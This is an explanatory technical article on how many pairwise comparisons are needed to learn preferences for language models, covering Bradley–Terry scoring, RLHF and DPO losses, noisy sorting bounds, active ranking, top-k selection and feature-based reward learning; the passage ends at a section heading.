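# How many comparisons are needed to pin down a behavioral preference

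## What one comparison tells, and what it is used to find

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to each way of continuing it. In its first and longest round of training, it learns to predict existing text, so at that point it imitates what people write, both good and bad. Developers then turn it into a usable assistant through preference tuning. They show a person or another model two responses to the same prompt, record which one the judge prefers, and adjust the model to make responses like the preferred one more likely. Each recorded judgment is called a comparison, or label.

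Developers use comparisons to shape habits that are hard to write as rules, such as how long an answer should run, when to refuse a request, and how to tell a user that a plan is bad. The number of comparisons needed to pin down such a habit depends mostly on how consistently judges prefer the better response and on what the developer wants to find out. A few dozen judgments can settle which of two responses people like more, but no number of judgments on that pair will show how the model should answer a different prompt.

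### How developers collect comparisons

People can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they can write the better one themselves. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert gives this as the reason for collecting comparisons. A labeler usually reads the prompt, sees two responses side by side and marks a choice on a scale. Some scales have five points with a tie in the middle. An early Anthropic project used eight points and no tie, so labelers had to choose. Most developers then discard how strongly the labeler preferred one response and keep only which was chosen and which was rejected. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that even the eight-point answers were reduced in this way.

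Human comparisons are expensive to collect. Lambert describes a smaller contract with a data vendor as costing about $500,000 and lasting six weeks, with much of the early batches wasted. Many teams therefore use a language model as the judge, or build pairs that a program can check, such as a correct and an incorrect solution to a math problem. The source of the responses also matters because models differ in phrasing, and developers prefer labels on responses from the model they are tuning or a closely related one. On-policy data consists of comparisons between responses from the model as it trains, while offline data uses responses from a fixed earlier model.

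Published counts of comparisons can represent very different amounts of evidence. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the 33,000 training prompts produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. But the pairs from one ranking aren't independent, because a labeler who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, their model overfitted in a single pass, fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. They then treated all the pairs from one prompt as a single unit.

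*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead had three to five annotators judge each pair on a six-point scale. The team averaged the three closest scores for each pair and dropped pairs where even those differed by more than two points. The 40,476 pairs in the dataset therefore rest on well over 120,000 human judgments, and the pairs that were hardest to agree on are missing.

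### From comparisons to a changed model

Learning from comparisons requires an assumption about how a judge's choices arise. The most common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 for tournaments and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized in 1952. It gives each response to a prompt x a score r, and sets the chance that response A beats response B equal to the logistic function σ of the difference between their scores:

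P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 0.4 gives the higher-scoring response a 60% chance, a lead of 1.1 gives it 75%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score leaves these chances the same, and comparisons can determine the scores only up to an additive constant.

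K responses form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, each with its own win probability, but the Bradley–Terry model has only K − 1 free parameters, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. For 100 responses, that means 99 unknowns instead of 4,950, and a comparison of A with B helps to predict how A would fare against C. This reduction depends on preferences fitting along a single line, which they don't when they run in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors.

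Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the older of the two main ways of using these scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, divide it into three phases. Developers begin by fine-tuning the language model on good example answers. They then sample pairs of responses from it, collect comparisons, and train a reward model, often a copy of the language model with a new last layer that puts out a single number. Training minimizes

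loss = −average of log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

so each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down, and pushes hardest where the reward model has the order wrong. In the last phase the language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm alters the policy, which is the rule by which the model turns a prompt into a probability for each response. The algorithm seeks the policy π with the highest value of

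average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting policy, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The number β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Developers include the penalty because the judges compared responses typical of π₀, and the reward model's scores become unreliable for very different responses.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without the separate reward model. The policy that maximizes the objective above has a known form: it multiplies each starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

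r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the last term cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss leaves a loss on the policy itself:

loss = −average of log σ(β log[π(winner) / π₀(winner)] − β log[π(loser) / π₀(loser)])

Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes this loss over a fixed set of comparisons. It uses no reward model and draws no new responses during training, so it is simpler to run and takes less compute than RLHF. It does not make the labels more informative, because RLHF and DPO start from the same records and usually from the same Bradley–Terry assumption.

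### Noise and information

A single comparison is weak evidence, because judges disagree with each other and with their own earlier choices. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In an experiment for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same response 68% of the time. They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response "much better", and 58.6% of the time, not far above chance, when they had called it "slightly better". With so few pairs, these retest percentages could easily be off by ten points or more, though a drop from strong to slight preferences is expected.

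Some pairs have no clear winner. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 independent judgments on each pair of responses to open-ended requests, and on some pairs the judges split almost evenly. In matters of taste, the "better" response can only mean the one that more than half of the relevant judges would choose. The margin is how far the probability that a judge chooses it exceeds one half. Choosing the other response counts as an error, and p is the probability of an error.

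Two judges agree with each other less often than each one picks the better response. If every judge picks the better response with probability q, two judges agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², since they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Agreement of 73% then corresponds to a q of about 84%. This calculation treats all pairs as equally hard, but real datasets mix obvious cases with near ties.

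Information theory gives the value of a noisy answer in bits, where one bit is the information in a reliable answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand. A comparison that is wrong with probability p carries at most 1 − H(p) bits. H is the binary entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which rises from 0 for a judge who never errs to 1 for a judge who tosses a coin. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, use 1 − H(p) as the yield of each comparison when they work out what sorting a list must cost. A judge who is right 90% of the time supplies about half a bit. At 75% the yield is 0.19 bits, and at 60% it is 0.029 bits, so that it takes some 34 comparisons to match the information in one answer from a perfect judge. These are maximums. A comparison between a careful answer and gibberish yields almost nothing however reliable the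 judge, because everyone knew the result in advance.

### Settling one pair

Suppose a developer wants to know which of two particular responses people prefer, asks n people independently, and goes with the majority. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance of a wrong verdict. If the margin is m,

P(the majority is wrong) ≤ e^(−2nm²)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must fall to 0.05, which happens once n reaches ln(20) / (2m²), or about 1.5 / m². That means 150 judgments are enough when the better response wins 60% of the time (m = 0.1), and 24 are enough when it wins 75% of the time (m = 0.25).

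The number of judgments needed therefore grows as one over the square of the margin m, so halving the margin quadruples it. This is because after n votes the better response leads by 2mn votes on average, while chance typically shifts the lead by roughly √n votes in either direction. At a 60% win rate, 25 votes give an expected lead of five and a typical scatter of five, which is too close to show reliably which response is better. A hundred votes give an expected lead of twenty and a typical scatter of ten. The information from each vote also scales with the square of the margin, since 1 − H(p) is close to 2.9m² bits when the margin is small.

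Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra comparisons. Going from 95% to 99% on the 60% pair raises the count from 150 to 231, because the count depends on the permitted error only through its logarithm.

The sample complexity of a problem is the number of comparisons needed to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. Researchers usually cannot compute it exactly, so they find upper and lower bounds. An upper bound is a number that is enough, which they prove by giving a method that succeeds with that many comparisons. The 150 votes from Hoeffding's formula are an upper bound. A lower bound is a number below which every possible method fails. For the 60% pair, the bit count gives a lower bound of 25, because choosing between two equally likely answers with 95% confidence takes about 0.71 bits and each comparison gives 0.029 bits. An exact binomial calculation shows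 that a simple majority vote needs fewer than 70. Hoeffding's formula overestimates the number needed, but it is easy to use and scales correctly with the margin.

A developer who counts votes as they arrive can also stop early. Gu and Xu analyze a rule that stops once the evidence for one response is strong enough, assuming the error rate is known. At a 60% win rate, the rule stops at a lead of eight votes, which takes at most 40 votes on average. At 75%, a lead of three is enough.

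| Chance that the better response wins | Margin | Most bits per comparison | Votes that suffice for 95% confidence | Average votes with early stopping, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 14,979 | 3,700 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 0.007 | 600 | 150 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.029 | 150 | 40 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.19 | 24 | 6 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.53 | 10 | 2.5 |

By this standard, even the 25 judges per pair in *Artificial Hivemind* are enough only when the better response wins about 75% of the time.

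All of these counts assume independent judgments, an assumption that can easily fail when the judges are models. *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data automatically, found that human annotators agreed with each other on nearly 80% of a sample of 300 prompts, while model annotators agreed with each other on more than 90%. The models may be applying the instructions more consistently, but they may also share mistakes. If five models are all biased toward long answers, their unanimous vote gives little more evidence than a single vote, and formulas for independent judges won't reveal the shared bias.

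### Five things a developer may want to know

"Pinning down a preference" can mean, at minimum, finding out which of two responses is better. A developer may instead want the best response in a list, a ranking of the whole list, a policy that does well on new prompts, or a learned value. The number of comparisons that is enough for one of these goals may not be enough for another.

Finding the best of ten responses takes nine comparisons, even with a judge who never errs, because each of the other nine responses has to lose at least once. A bit count always gives a valid lower bound, but here that bound is only four comparisons, since identifying one response out of ten takes 3.3 bits and each comparison gives at most one.

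Finding the full order of the same ten responses takes many more comparisons. There are about 3.6 million possible orders, so picking out the right one takes 21.8 bits, or at least 22 comparisons from a perfect judge. If each comparison is wrong 40% of the time, the minimum for 95% confidence rises to about 700. Giving each pair of neighbors in the list the number of comparisons budgeted for one pair is not enough, because nine independent verdicts that are each 95% reliable are all correct only 63% of the time. *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows that, when the error rate is fixed and each comparison can be chosen based on earlier results, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to K for finding the best of K responses and to K log K for finding the full order.

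Training a policy to do well on new prompts is a different kind of target, because the policy will be judged on responses that no one has compared. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, define success as a small gap in true reward, averaged over prompts, between the best possible response and the one the trained policy picks. This doesn't require 150 votes on each pair, since a reward model pools single votes from thousands of different pairs to learn what the winners have in common. But pooling works only to the extent that the data has coverage, meaning that the compared responses represent those the target policy would give. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao construct cases in which the reward estimate converges on the kinds of comparison in the data, yet a policy that always picks the top-scoring response stays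 at least 0.1 short of the best, however many comparisons it has. This can happen because a rare response gets a high score by luck. A more cautious method that lowers the scores of rarely compared responses closes the gap. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) also treats the reward that comparisons recover and the performance that follows from it as separate questions.

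A learned value is a tendency that carries over to unfamiliar situations, holds when it conflicts with other aims, and survives further training. A surface shift, by contrast, changes only wording, format or opening phrases, or appears only on prompts like those in training. Ouyang and colleagues were careful to describe InstructGPT as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to "human values". Suppose judges consistently prefer responses in which a model admits an error. A model tuned on their choices may have become more honest about its mistakes in general, or it may have learned to open with an apology when a user complains. If every prompt in the dataset contains a complaint, both kinds of model produce the preferred responses, and a thousand more comparisons of the same sort would fit them equally well. Distinguishing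 them requires tests in situations the comparisons didn't cover.

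## Putting a fixed list of responses in order

A developer with several responses to one prompt may want to rank them from best to worst. InstructGPT's labelers, for example, ranked up to nine at a time. Because the list is fixed, the ranking doesn't have to generalize to new prompts, and the task is a form of sorting, which computer scientists have studied for decades. Sixteen responses form 120 pairs, but ordering them can take anywhere from about a dozen comparisons to many thousands, depending on how often judges err, how close the responses are in quality, and what the developer already knows about them.

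### Sorting without errors

Suppose judges never err and their choices fit a single order. Sixteen responses have 16! possible orders, about 21 trillion. Since a comparison gives at most one bit, a method that always finds the right order of n responses needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons. For sixteen responses, that is 44.25, so at least 45 comparisons are needed. The true minimum is slightly higher, because a comparison can't always split the remaining orders in half. Stober and Weiß (2022), in *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements*, proved by exhaustive computer search that no method can always sort sixteen items with 45 comparisons, but a method from 1959 does it with 46.

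The other 74 pairs need no comparison because their results follow from the comparisons already made. The saving grows with the length of the list, since log₂(n!) is close to n log₂ n for large n, while the number of pairs grows with the square of n. A thousand responses form 499,500 pairs, but the lower bound for sorting them is 8,530 comparisons.

### What errors add

Gu and Xu consider judges who pick the worse response with the same probability on every pair and whose errors are independent, even when a pair is repeated. If that probability is 25%, each comparison yields at most 0.19 bits of information. Ordering sixteen responses then takes at least 235 comparisons for practical certainty, or about 220 for 95% confidence.

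On long lists, even the best method needs more than this. Gu and Xu proved that the number of comparisons that is both necessary and sufficient is, to leading order,

n log₂ n × [ 1 / (1 − H(p)) + 1 / ((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p)) ]

The term with 1 − H(p) counts the comparisons needed to find each response's place. Specifying the full order takes about n log₂ n bits, and each comparison supplies at most 1 − H(p) bits. For sixteen responses, n log₂ n is 64, and dividing by 1 − H(p) = 0.189 gives about 339 comparisons.

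The rest of the formula counts the comparisons needed to put neighboring responses in the right order. A list is correct only if all its neighboring pairs are correct, so the chance of error on each pair has to fall to about 1/n. Each vote of a response's lead multiplies the odds in its favor by (1 − p)/p, which is 3 in this example. With sixteen responses, the odds need to reach about 16 to 1, which takes a lead of about 2.5 votes. The better response gains half a vote per comparison on average, so reaching that lead takes about five comparisons. Over sixteen responses, this adds 81 comparisons, for a total of about 420.

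The two numbers of comparisons add up, which isn't obvious, since one comparison might serve both purposes. To show this, Gu and Xu divided the true order into short runs of neighbors. They then made the problem easier by letting a comparison of two items from the same run reveal, without error, that they belong together. Assigning every item to its run still takes about n log₂ n / (1 − H(p)) comparisons between items from different runs. Settling the order of neighbors takes additional comparisons within runs.

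The method that reaches the bound resembles quicksort, a standard sorting method that divides a list around chosen items. It sorts a random sample of the items, uses quick but slightly unreliable searches to place the others between them, and then carefully sorts each short stretch and moves the few misplaced items. Earlier methods inserted items one at a time into a growing list. Any method that relies only on such insertions needs twice as many comparisons to tell neighboring items apart, which would raise the total in the example to about 500.

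The formula is asymptotic, meaning it becomes accurate only as the list grows without limit, so 420 comparisons may not be enough for sixteen responses. It counts 64 bits of information, but the order contains only about 44. If each of the fifteen neighboring pairs independently had a one-in-sixteen chance of being wrong, the whole order would be right only 38% of the time.

A simpler plan with a firmer estimate is to follow the 46-comparison method and, at each step, collect votes until one response leads by seven. This takes about 14 votes a step, or at most 644 in total on average, and gives the correct order about 98% of the time. The best possible method for sixteen responses at 95% confidence therefore needs between about 220 and 644 comparisons.

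These counts assume that repeating a question produces a new judgment. But a person may remember their earlier answer, and a program may return a stored one. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where repeating a comparison always repeats its error. Perfect sorting is then impossible. For two neighbors in the true order, any other item ranks either above both or below both, so only comparing them directly shows which comes first. If that answer is wrong, no other comparison can correct it.

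The best achievable guarantee in this setting is that every item ends up within a constant multiple of log n places of its true position. Geissmann and colleagues give a fast method that achieves this when the error rate is constant and below 25%, a range that just excludes the example. A developer who needs the exact order has to find more judges who err independently.

### Ranking by win rate

A constant error rate is convenient for proofs, but it implies that judges confuse the best response with the second best as often as with the worst. Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, drop this assumption. They let each pair have its own win probability, even if the preferences run in a circle, and order the items by their Borda scores. The Borda score of an item is its chance of beating an opponent picked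 at random from the rest of the list:

Borda score of i = average over all other items j of P(i beats j)

If the better response in every pair wins 75% of the time, the best of the sixteen has a Borda score of 0.75 and the worst has 0.25. Each step down the list lowers the score by 1/30.

Ranking responses by win rate isn't always the same as ranking them by how much people benefit. Suppose 60% of users reliably prefer A by a modest amount, while 40% strongly prefer B. A wins most comparisons, but B may give more satisfaction on average. Aiyer and Shao (2026) explain in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that even an unlimited number of users may not reveal this if each user makes only one comparison.

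Heckel and colleagues' active ranking algorithm estimates Borda scores and stops working on each item once its place is clear:

1. Compare every unsettled item with an opponent chosen at random from the whole list, and update its win rate.
2. Calculate how far the win rates could still be off. After t rounds, the algorithm uses α = √(ln(125 n ln(1.12 t) / δ) / t), where δ is the permitted chance of a wrong ranking.
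3. Settle an item's place once its win rate is more than 4α below that of the item just above and more than 4α above that of the item just below.
4. Stop testing settled items, except as opponents for others, and repeat until every item has a place.

A developer who wants only the top four can run the same procedure and check only the boundary between fourth and fifth place.

Because α shrinks roughly as one over the square root of t, telling apart two scores that differ by g takes on the order of 1/g² rounds. The algorithm's total cost is at most a constant times

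log(n/δ) × (sum over all items of 1/gap²)

with an extra factor that grows extremely slowly as the gaps shrink. An item's gap is the distance from its Borda score to the nearest score from which the ranking has to separate it. Heckel and colleagues also proved a lower bound with the same sum. It covers every method that has to work for arbitrary win probabilities, provided that these stay away from zero and one.

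The Bradley–Terry model replaces 120 unknown win probabilities with fifteen free parameters, but Heckel and colleagues proved that it reduces the number of comparisons needed by at most a logarithmic factor when outcomes are noisy. Two versions of the sixteen-response list illustrate why. In the first, the better response wins 75% of the time on every pair. In the second, win probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced scores, and the best response beats the worst 75% of the time. The sums below leave out constants and logarithms, so they are useful for judging which case needs more comparisons but don't give the actual number.

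| List of sixteen | Margin between neighbors | Sum of 1/margin² | Borda gap between neighbors | Sum of 1/gap² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% on every pair | 0.25 | 256 | 0.033 | 14,400 |
| Bradley–Terry, best beats worst 75% of the time | 0.018 | 47,800 | 0.018 to 0.019 | 47,100 |

In the Bradley–Terry list, random opponents separate two neighbors about as well as a direct comparison does, so a method that knows the model has little left to exploit. In the constant-error list, the two neighbors do equally well against everyone else, so only a direct comparison separates them, and most comparisons with random opponents are wasted. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, point out that the number of comparisons guaranteed to be enough for active ranking on such a list grows as n³ log n, while sorting needs only n log n.

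The constant-error list doesn't fit the Bradley–Terry model. If neighbors had odds of 3 to 1 under that model, the best of sixteen responses would beat the worst with odds of 3¹⁵ to 1, or about 14 million to 1. Most outcomes on such a list would be nearly certain. In that case, Heckel and colleagues' result no longer holds, and sorting methods can save many comparisons.

Their simulations with ten items are consistent with this. Two methods designed for Bradley–Terry or similarly regular preferences used fewer comparisons than active ranking only when the outcome of the most lopsided pair was nearly certain. When the researchers replaced some of the win probabilities with random numbers, those two methods failed much more often, while active ranking stayed accurate. With noisy judges, then, assuming Bradley–Terry preferences saves few comparisons and risks an inaccurate ranking.

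Under the published formula for α, active ranking would need about three million comparisons to sort the constant-error list with a formal guarantee of 95% confidence. The narrower intervals that Heckel and colleagues used in simulations would still require roughly 100,000. After 256 rounds, the published rule settles an item's position only if its win rate differs from its neighbor's by at least 88 percentage points.

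This may explain a disappointing result in *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025), which tested active ranking on two datasets with budgets of 8 to 256 comparisons. Active ranking was barely more accurate than counting wins. An algorithm that settles nothing within its budget is only counting wins against random opponents. Active ranking was also harder to run in parallel, because each round depends on the one before.

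### Near-ties and the top of the list

When the developer wants the exact order, the responses that are nearly tied account for most of the cost. Ren, Liu and Shroff's 2019 bound for exact ranking uses margins in direct comparisons instead of Borda gaps. If mᵢ is the smallest margin between item i and any other, their method needs at most a constant times

sum over all items of (1/mᵢ²) × (log(n/δ) + log log(1/mᵢ))

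The algorithm doesn't need the margins in advance. It guesses a margin for each new item and tries to insert the item into the sorted list. If the evidence is too weak, it returns "unsure" and tries again with a smaller guess. The researchers proved a nearly matching lower bound, which holds even when the comparisons are known to follow the Bradley–Terry model. Showing judges several responses at once and asking only for their favorite lowers this bound by at most a constant factor.

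In the finely graded Bradley–Terry list, the better of two neighbors wins only 51.8% of the time. By Hoeffding's formula, settling one such pair with 95% confidence takes about 4,500 judgments, compared with 24 for the best and worst responses. According to the sums in the table, ranking this list exactly takes nearly 190 times as many judgments as ranking the constant-error list, even though no pair in the constant-error list is more lopsided than the best and worst responses here. The extra judgments go toward distinctions that hardly matter, because swapping two neighbors loses almost no quality.

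*Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?* (2025), a study of sorting with language-model judges, warns that these judges can be inconsistent when two documents are nearly equivalent. A theory that assumes each pair has a stable win probability is therefore most doubtful for close pairs, which take up most of the comparisons.

A developer can avoid many of these near-ties by asking only for the best k responses, in any order. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2020) study this task in *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons* under two conditions that the Bradley–Terry model satisfies. Judges must distinguish distant items at least as reliably as closer ones, and the margin between two items must not exceed the sum of their margins with any item ranked between them. The number of comparisons needed to find the exact top k again depends on a sum of 1/margin², but each item's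 margin is now measured against the nearest item on the other side of the cut-off.

For the top four of the finely graded list, this sum is about 9,000, less than a fifth of the sum for the full order. The fourth and fifth responses account for two-thirds of it. Adaptive choice matters here because it concentrates comparisons on those two. Spreading comparisons evenly over the list would take roughly five times as many, by the bounds that Heckel and colleagues compare.

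Tolerating small mistakes removes the remaining near-ties. Ren, Liu and Shroff call a set of k items good enough if each of them beats every item left out with probability at least 1/2 − ε. Finding such a set takes on the order of

(n/ε²) × log(k/δ)

comparisons, and they proved that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from a constant factor. One of their methods picks an item at random and compares the others with it. It then sorts them into clearly better, clearly worse and too close to call, and continues with whichever pile contains the cut-off. With ε = 0.05, responses one or two places apart in the finely graded list count as interchangeable. The factor of about 3,000 that each response at the cut-off contributes to the exact sum falls to 400.

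These bounds show how the number of comparisons needed grows, but not the constant factor. In *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) determined the constant for the Bradley–Terry model and similar score models. A wrong top four must reverse at least one pair made up of a response in the true top four and one outside it, and sixteen responses have 4 × 12 = 48 such pairs. Their algorithm repeatedly estimates which of these pairs would be easiest to get wrong, then chooses the comparisons, from all 120 possible pairs, that help most to rule out that mistake. It stops when reversing any of the 48 pairs would make the recorded answers far less likely.

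As the permitted chance of error approaches zero, the algorithm's average number of comparisons approaches the theoretical minimum, including the constant factor. This guarantee holds only in the limit, so it doesn't bound how far the algorithm is from that minimum at an ordinary confidence level such as 95%.

### When a few known features explain the order

The methods so far ignore what the responses contain. If the developer knows how the responses differ, and preferences depend on only a few of those differences, far fewer comparisons may be enough. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that each item has a known position in a space with d dimensions. For responses, two dimensions might be length and formality. They also assume that the judge has an ideal point in that space, unknown to the developer, and always prefers whichever of two items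 is closer to it.

With two dimensions, the responses are points on a map. The line halfway between any two responses separates the places closer to one from the places closer to the other, so a comparison shows which side of the line the ideal point is on. The 120 lines for sixteen responses divide the map into at most 6,701 regions, each corresponding to one possible order. Picking one of 6,701 orders takes at least 13 error-free comparisons, compared with 45 when all 21 trillion orders are possible. For a long list of n responses in d dimensions, the number of possible orders grows like n^(2d), so identifying one takes about 2d log₂ n bits.

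Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm comes within a constant factor of this bound on average. It adds the items in random order and asks the judge to compare a new item with one already ranked only when the earlier answers and known positions don't determine the result. Once k items are in place, the region that contains the ideal point is usually small, and the chance that a new dividing line crosses it is on the order of d/k². The judge therefore has to answer only about d/k of the k possible comparisons for the next item, and adding up d/k over the whole list gives a total proportional to d log n. In simulations with 100 items, the algorithm never used more than twice the minimum number of comparisons.

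Choosing pairs at random loses almost all of this saving. Most dividing lines pass far from the ideal point, so the results of those comparisons follow from other answers. The results for the few lines that border the ideal point's region can't be inferred this way, and a random selection is likely to miss at least one. If the developer picks m of the N pairs at random, the chance of pinning down the order is at most about (m/N)^d, where d is the number of dimensions. For sixteen responses in two dimensions, a 50% chance takes at least 85 of the 120 pairs, and a 95% chance takes at least 117.

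The d log n result assumes that the developer knows every item's position, that distance from a single ideal point explains the preferences, and that the answers contain no errors. It is also an average over all the orders that the positions allow. In two or more dimensions, some arrangements of the items require at least n − 1 comparisons.

If errors are independent, the algorithm can take a majority vote on each open question, which raises the number of comparisons to the order of d log² n / (1 − 2p)² for a fixed confidence level. If errors repeat, it can recover only an approximate order. *As you like it* (2018), a later paper on the same kind of preference, also found that adaptive choice helps substantially, but its scheme requires items at freely chosen positions, which a fixed list doesn't provide.

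Jamieson and Nowak tested the version of their algorithm for repeated errors on human judgments of how similar 100 sounds were. With a two-dimensional map, the algorithm used only 14.5% of the possible comparisons, and its order differed from the human judgments on 31% of pairs. Much of this error came from the map, which differed from the judgments on 23% of pairs. Adding a third dimension lowered each error rate by only two percentage points. They had computed the map from the same similarity data, so the 14.5% doesn't include the judgments needed to build it.

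## Learning a reward or a policy that works on new prompts

Ranking methods need at least one comparison for nearly every item, and a language model has far too many possible responses for that. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a single prompt has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. Even a complete ranking of them would give no information about responses to the next prompt, because the bounds for ranking a list treat every item as a separate unknown. Comparisons can shape behavior on new prompts only if a judgment on one pair is also evidence about pairs that no one has compared.

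### Sharing evidence through features

Jamieson and Nowak saved comparisons by giving every item a known position on a map. Zhu and colleagues apply a similar idea to prompts and responses. They assume a fixed function φ that turns each prompt and response into d numbers, called features, and a score that is a weighted sum of them:

r(x, y) = θ₁φ₁(x, y) + θ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + θ_dφ_d(x, y)

The weights θ are unknown but the same for every prompt. For a language model, φ is usually the pretrained network without its last layer, so the features are the numbers the network computes just before it predicts the next token.

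If a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features, then under the Bradley–Terry model its chance of winning depends only on how its features differ from the other response's. Suppose a judge chooses between two recipes for the same cake that differ in length and warmth of tone. The choice is evidence about the weights on length and warmth, and those weights also help score two answers to a legal question.

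A fixed list of responses is the special case in which each response has its own feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for all others. The number of features, d, then equals the number of responses, and the weights are the scores. Using features reduces the number of comparisons needed only when d is much smaller than the number of responses.

This approach works only if the true score is a weighted sum of the features. If the features in φ don't separate true statements from false ones, no choice of weights can reward truthfulness, so the estimate will be wrong however many labels the developer collects. Developers usually train the whole network on the comparisons, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, so the features change too. That makes a good fit more likely, but the theorem no longer applies to the reward model.

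### How many comparisons the weights need

To estimate the weights, the developer looks for those that make the recorded winners most probable. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, and it minimizes the same loss as ordinary reward-model training. Zhu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

typical error ≤ (C/γ) × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

The typical error is the root mean square error in the predicted score differences across the pairs in the dataset. C is a fixed number that the proof doesn't specify, and γ shrinks as the range of possible scores widens.

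In the proof, the loss rises by at least γ times the squared error as the weights move away from the true ones. Randomness in the judges' choices also tilts the loss to one side, with a slope of order √(d/n), because d weights are estimated from n noisy labels. The fitted weights can therefore be off by only about √(d/n)/γ, the error at which the rise cancels the tilt.

A developer cares less about this error than about the policy's shortfall, meaning how far its average true reward falls below the best possible. With good coverage and a cautious choice of policy, the shortfall is also of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n). Zhu and colleagues proved that no method can improve on √(d/n) in the worst case, apart from a constant factor. Leaving out γ and coverage for now, and calling the permitted shortfall ε, the number of comparisons needed is

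n ≈ C² × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

The last layer of Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized open model, is about 4,000 numbers wide. With d = 4,000, a permitted shortfall of 0.1, 95% confidence and C set to 1, the formula gives about 400,000 comparisons. A shortfall of 0.1 is small, since a response that scores 0.1 below the best one still beats it 47.5% of the time. By Hoeffding's formula, finding the better response in one such pair takes about 2,400 comparisons, so 400,000 comparisons would cover only 167 pairs if each pair were tested separately.

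The 400,000 figure could be far off, because no one knows the constant C. If C were 3, the number would be 3.6 million, and if C were one-third, it would be 44,000. The factor γ is at most one-quarter, so putting it back multiplies the number by at least 16. The formula also covers the hardest rewards that fit the assumptions, and the actual reward may be much easier to learn. Measured learning curves are a better guide to how many comparisons are needed.

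The formula is more useful for showing how the number of comparisons scales than for predicting the number itself. Halving the permitted shortfall quadruples the number of comparisons, and doubling the number of features roughly doubles it. As with a single pair, raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra comparisons, and going from 95% to 99.9% adds fewer than 400.

The number of features that matter may be far below 4,000. In the proof, d is an upper limit on a sum with one term for each independent direction in which features can vary:

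effective dimension = sum over directions of s / (s + λ)

Here s is the average squared difference between the compared responses in that direction, and λ is a small number that the developer chooses to stabilize the estimate. A direction adds nearly 1 to the sum if responses differ a lot in it, and nearly 0 if they hardly differ. If the responses differ mainly in 40 ways, the effective dimension is close to 40. Stabilizing the estimate also adds an error that grows with λ, so this approach works only when small differences in the directions that add nearly 0 don't affect the reward much.

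| Effective dimension | Comparisons for a shortfall of 0.1 | Comparisons for a shortfall of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 400,300 | 1,601,200 |
| 400 | 40,300 | 161,200 |
| 40 | 4,300 | 17,200 |

All of these counts set C to 1 and leave out γ. Zhu and colleagues remark that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie close to a low-dimensional surface, but they don't measure its dimension. The table therefore shows how many comparisons a low dimension would save in theory, which may differ from the saving in a real model.

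When labelers rank several responses at once, n in these bounds is the number of rankings, not the number of pairs in them, so InstructGPT's rankings would count once per prompt. Splitting the rankings into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did, still gives a valid estimate. Zhu and colleagues showed that when the dataset is large, fitting whole rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two items, is more efficient than splitting them.

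### A greedy policy misled by one comparison

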